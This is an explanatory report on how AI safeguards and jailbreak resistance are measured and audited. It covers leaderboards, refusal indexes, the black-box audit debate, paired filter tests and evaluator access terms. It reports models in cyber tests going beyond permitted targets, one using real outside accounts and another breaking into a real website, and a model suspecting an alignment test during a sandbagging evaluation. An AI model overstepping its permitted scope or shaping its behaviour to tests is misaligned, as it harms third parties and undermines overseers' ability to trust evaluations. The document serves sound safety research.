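This is slightly worse than using Opus 4.8 for everything. The calculation is hypothetical, but a company that uses Fable 5 through the API shouldn't assume the result applies to the app.

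### Rankings with different units

In a second comparison, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models from different providers and reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). By contrast, Franco's whole campaign produced 620 confirmed successes against Fable 5.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. An attack that works on one request in twenty would add many successes to Franco's count but would not appear in FAR.AI's ranking.

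FAR.AI also reports how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak: about $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000 for either model. This lower bound separates both models from the other two, but it can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

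Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses yet another unit, the chance of a break within one attempt. On its test of whether models help with chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Neither figure is comparable with Franco's 5.02%, which is measured over a whole search per goal. In Gray Swan's public competition figures, an attempt is a single message. Participants broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) did so at least once.

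One remedy is to publish several rates for each model. After testing 15 closed models, Cisco recommends that developers report results separately for each family of attack. It also suggests a manual review of any model whose rates under two test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Anyone comparing open and closed models also has to decide which safeguards to include. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that covers 56 models. The index tests proprietary models at their developers' own endpoints, with whatever filters those include, and open models on Artificial Analysis' own machines, without filters.

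The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis wrote to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate.

When a weighted average combines a system's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones, the choice of weights can decide the ranking. For example, one system might refuse 98% of harmful requests and answer 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the first scores 88.7 and the second 91.7. If refusals count four times as much, the first scores 92.4 and the second 91.0.

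Artificial Analysis explains the unequal treatment of filters by saying that the test simulates what a "motivated actor" could do. This is reasonable because someone who wants harmful instructions from an open model can download it and run it without a filter, but cannot do so with a closed model. Testing the open models with a filter would measure a protection that this person can leave out.

The index therefore measures how reliably each model, in the form an outsider can obtain, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. It does not show which developer trained its model better. For example, a closed model that would answer 30% of harmful requests, behind a filter that independently blocks 90% of them, fails on 3%. An open model that answers 10% with no filter looks worse, although its refusal training is stronger. Artificial Analysis also examines whether refusals came from the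 API or the model, but this doesn't establish whose training was better.

The index also does not measure how safe an open model is inside a company's product. Artificial Analysis hopes the index will help businesses choose models, but a business that deploys an open model can add its own filter, so the model's refusal score may understate how safe the product would be. A fairer test for this purpose would put the same filter in front of every open model and also report the harmless requests the filter blocks.

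The same score may overstate the model's safety against a determined attacker, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusal training as well as the filter. Franco's attacking models were open models with their refusal training removed, so they didn't refuse to write the attacks.

The choice of harms also limits the ranking. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or offensive hacking, which makes the success criteria easier to agree on. It omits bias, manipulation and most questions of privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. But Fable 5.1's weakest subcategory in Franco's study was psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, and a ranking that omits manipulation would not show that weakness.

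## What further access would settle

Artificial Analysis could test open models without a filter because it ran them on its own machines. With a closed model, only the provider can switch off the filter, share the filter's scores or give access to the training records. Auditors disagree about how much of this access they need.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues gave five arguments in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, answered each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe.

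Casper and colleagues note that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. O'Neil replied that instead of guessing, she collects all the historical data she can, from the companies or through regulators, and looks at how the system treated real people.

Casper and colleagues also object that auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. O'Neil agrees but doesn't see this as a flaw. She thinks an audit should find out whether something is going wrong, such as a healthcare algorithm treating Black patients badly, and that the people who repair the system can work out where the fault lies.

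Black-box results can also mislead, because a system might pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can change the output on the tested cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil, however, said an auditor needn't care about the reasoning if the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

Casper and colleagues say that black-box explanations of a system's decisions are often wrong, and that black-box tests give developers little help in fixing problems. O'Neil accepted both points. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that an auditor who also earns money from fixing problems has a conflict of interest.

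Casper and colleagues describe what more access would allow. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, or attack the model's internal activity directly. Further training on a few harmful examples can reveal whether the model still has an ability that safety training suppressed. Internal documents help the auditor choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

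The two sides partly mean different things by "black-box". The company records O'Neil uses would count as documentary access under the definitions of Casper and colleagues. Such records can show how the system treated other users, which someone with only an API key can't see, but they don't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

O'Neil is largely right about claims that a deployed product harms its users. A confirmed set of immobiliser instructions, or records that show worse treatment of one group, can establish the harm without anyone inspecting the model's internals. Her standard of consistently passing tests is less reliable when the provider can recognise the tests.

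Casper and colleagues are right about claims concerning the cause of a failure, and O'Neil concedes the point. The cause matters to anyone judging whether a repair will last, because a provider that blocked the reported prompts has fixed less than one that removed the underlying weakness.

Neither black-box nor white-box audits can currently establish that failures are absent. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. White-box evidence can be stronger. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters conservative and liberal users with different answers. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to, that would be better evidence against the problem than many even-handed replies. But the researchers call such methods imperfect and the thorough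 analysis of large models an open challenge.

Even limited extra access can change the interpretation of a clean result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the evaluator Apollo Research of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model still got almost every question right, which is all a black-box tester would have seen. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the control samples.

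Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it ties the evidence directly to the system, works with any design and doesn't expose trade secrets. But black-box access can't reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it must bring the evidence. One confirmed failure overturns the presumption that a system never gives certain instructions. But if a system is presumed unsafe until its provider proves otherwise, a run of failed attacks through an API will rarely be enough.

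### The least access for each question

| Question | Least access that answers it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system change between two dates? | A snapshot that also fixes the filters and hidden instructions, or a complete log of changes | How a logged change affects requests nobody tested |
| Did the model or a filter stop a response? | A block flag that names the stage, with the filter's version | What the model would have written |
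| What does each layer contribute? | The same model with and without its filters | How attackers would adapt to each version |
| Where is the threshold? | The filter's scores and the threshold itself | Whether a high score means serious harm |
| Did the reward model cause the refusals? | Reward scores, training settings and the model from before that stage | What a different reward would have produced |
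| Are there no failures? | No current form of access | |

The first four rows don't require the model's weights. A provider could answer most questions about drift, attribution and thresholds with better records and a way to turn the filter on and off. This is much less than the full white-box access Casper and colleagues recommend for the most demanding audits.

Switching the filter off would help most with the invented log. Suppose the provider reran the 294 blocked requests without the filter, and the judge flagged 21 of the answers. The estimated unfiltered rate would be (84 + 21) / 980 = 10.7%. With the log alone, it could be anywhere from 8.6% to 38.6%. The tester would also learn that the filter had stopped about 21 flagged answers and blocked 273 requests that the model would have refused or answered without a flag. Some sampling error would remain, but the tester could reduce it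 by sending more requests.

To separate the filter's effect from that of refusal training, a tester also needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. With both safeguards switched on and off, there are four combinations. The harmful-answer rates here are invented:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful-only version | 90% | 12% |
| Version with refusal training | 20% | 8% |

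The filter lets through 12 / 90 = 13% of the harmful answers from the helpful-only version, but 8 / 20 = 40% of those from the version with refusal training. It is therefore weakest on requests that get past the training, where it matters most. If the filter had worked as well on the refusal-trained version as on the helpful-only one, the full system would have failed on only 2.7% of requests.

The influence of a reward model is harder to establish because a tester can't determine it from responses alone. With more access, the tester could compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If refusals jump between the last checkpoint before the reward stage and the first one after it, that stage probably caused the jump. To show that a particular feature of the reward was responsible, the developer would have to repeat the training with that feature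 changed.

### A paired test of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic sells two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that come close to the pair such a test needs. They share one network but have different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, describes the newer pair the same way.

Anthropic's system card already contains a rough comparison. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build a working attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 exploited more than half of the 41 flaws to gain full control over the code the engine ran. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. This is good evidence that the classifiers, rather than a lack of skill, keep Fable 5 from completing such attacks. But Anthropic did not try to evade the safeguards in its cyber evaluations of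 Fable 5, and ExploitBench contains no harmless security work on which to count false alarms.

A fuller test would send each request to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 several times, in random order and on the same day. It would use the API for both, with the same system prompt and settings and no fallback. When Fable 5 blocked a request, the tester could use Mythos 5's answers to estimate what Fable 5 would have written without the block.

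The test assumes that the two models differ only in their classifiers. Model equality testing can partly check this assumption on harmless requests that trigger no classifier, where the two models' answers should come from the same distribution. If it finds a difference, something other than the classifiers also differs between the models.

The choice of pair affects what the gap measures:

| Comparison | What differs | What the gap measures |
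|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards lifted, both through the API | The cyber classifiers | The effect of those classifiers |
| Fable 5 in the app and Mythos 5 through the API | Classifiers, fallback and system prompt | The difference between two products |
| Fable 5 and an early helpful-only version | Classifiers, refusal training and stage of training | A mixture that the test can't separate |

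The first comparison is also imperfect. Mythos 5 keeps its refusal training, and Anthropic lifts only some safeguards for its users, so a cybersecurity partner can't use it to measure the biology classifiers. Anthropic vets those users and may monitor or restrict their accounts differently. In a long attack, the two conversations diverge once a classifier intervenes, so later turns can no longer be compared as pairs.

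In Anthropic's tests for the 5.1 release, the safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The early helpful-only version in the third comparison is the one Anthropic used for its biological red-teaming. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous capabilities to resemble the final model's but did not compare them directly.

The cyber safeguard also depends on the model's internal activity. Its first stage is a probe that reads this activity and passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier, so retraining the model could change what the probe flags even if the probe itself is unchanged.

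Few outsiders could run this test, because Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to approved users. The result would also become outdated quickly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use, and that Anthropic can retune the classifiers used for the other score at any time.

### What approved evaluators receive

Companies give selected evaluators more access than an ordinary API account provides, but the terms vary. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared the terms for models released in 2025, based partly on companies' survey answers. The table adds Anthropic's testing period from Charnock and colleagues.

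| Company and model | Fullest access described | Longest period | Prompts and answers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshots before release | About 1 week | Not stored | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version without filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stored on request, where feasible | Needs approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Not stored | Google's staff write the reports |
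| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version without filters | Over 5 weeks | Not stored | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version without filters | Not given | Not stored | Free after release |

The comparison found no mention of external testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A week leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a clean result from a short test is weaker evidence than one from a long test.

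Government institutes have received the most access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two institutes model versions that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, live classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design and a list of known weaknesses. The testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. UK AISI confirmed that both companies had shared non-public tools and safeguard details.

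In 2026 Anthropic gave external evaluators versions of its new model with and without harmlessness training. But the launch announcement mentions no exception for evaluators to the 30-day retention rule, so a tester who wants to keep prompts secret for a second round now has to negotiate one.

Contracts also affect which findings reach the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from agreements that require evaluators to get written approval before publishing work on unreleased models and that treat those models' outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Still, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing else or lacked permission to publish other findings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) nevertheless ranked OpenAI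 first for risk assessment, partly because it works with diverse external testers.

### Testers without an agreement

Everyone else works under the ordinary terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often claimed in their documents to support independent research without stating when red-teaming would break the rules. Enforcement was often lax, but the risk of losing an account put researchers off. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. As a result, the most widely used models may get less independent testing than less popular ones.

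The proposal asked companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts would also improve the data. If a provider suspends accounts after a series of successful attacks, the test stops early because of its own results, and the remaining goals go untested. Neither promise would give the tester any new information about the filters or the model.

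Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must let qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code calls for giving evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse the test prompts and answers without the evaluators' permission.

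The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but doesn't define how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from black-box access for minor updates to white-box access for models with a step change in ability. They also note that during longer tests before release, the model may change so much that the evaluators' version no longer matches the one customers get.

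The AI Act gives the European Commission powers of access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft regulation that would extend these powers to weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider's own employees have. An independent tester with an API account would gain none of these powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that access elsewhere largely depends on what the developer chooses to give.

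### Reasons for secrecy and ways to limit it

Providers have good reason to hide filter scores. The government testers who received Anthropic's scores used them to refine their attacks, and criminals could do the same. Disclosing thresholds and lists of known weaknesses carries a similar risk. A version number that changes with every filter update would help attackers much less, and testers could still use it to avoid pooling results from different versions of the filter.

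Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees who move between companies may pose a greater risk, and that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules and legal penalties.

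Unfiltered models can also do damage during a test. OpenAI (2026) reported that UK AISI ran cyber tests with internet access and the filters off, and found 19 cases in which models went beyond the permitted targets. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, a configuration error left OpenAI's models connected to the internet, and one broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. These incidents support stricter isolation for such tests, but they are a weaker argument against sharing block flags or change logs, which give a model no new abilities.

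Several arrangements fall between publishing everything and sharing nothing. Evaluators can run approved analyses on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights. They can develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive material, they can work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a think-tank study that Google supported, matches kinds of access to their security risks and calls for shared access tiers.

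An accredited evaluator could confidentially review the thresholds and unfiltered answers, then publish how much the filter contributes and whether it changed during the test. The public would have to trust the evaluator, because nobody else could repeat the work. That trust would be easier to justify if the contract let the provider remove thresholds and attack details from the published report, but not the findings or the description of the system tested.
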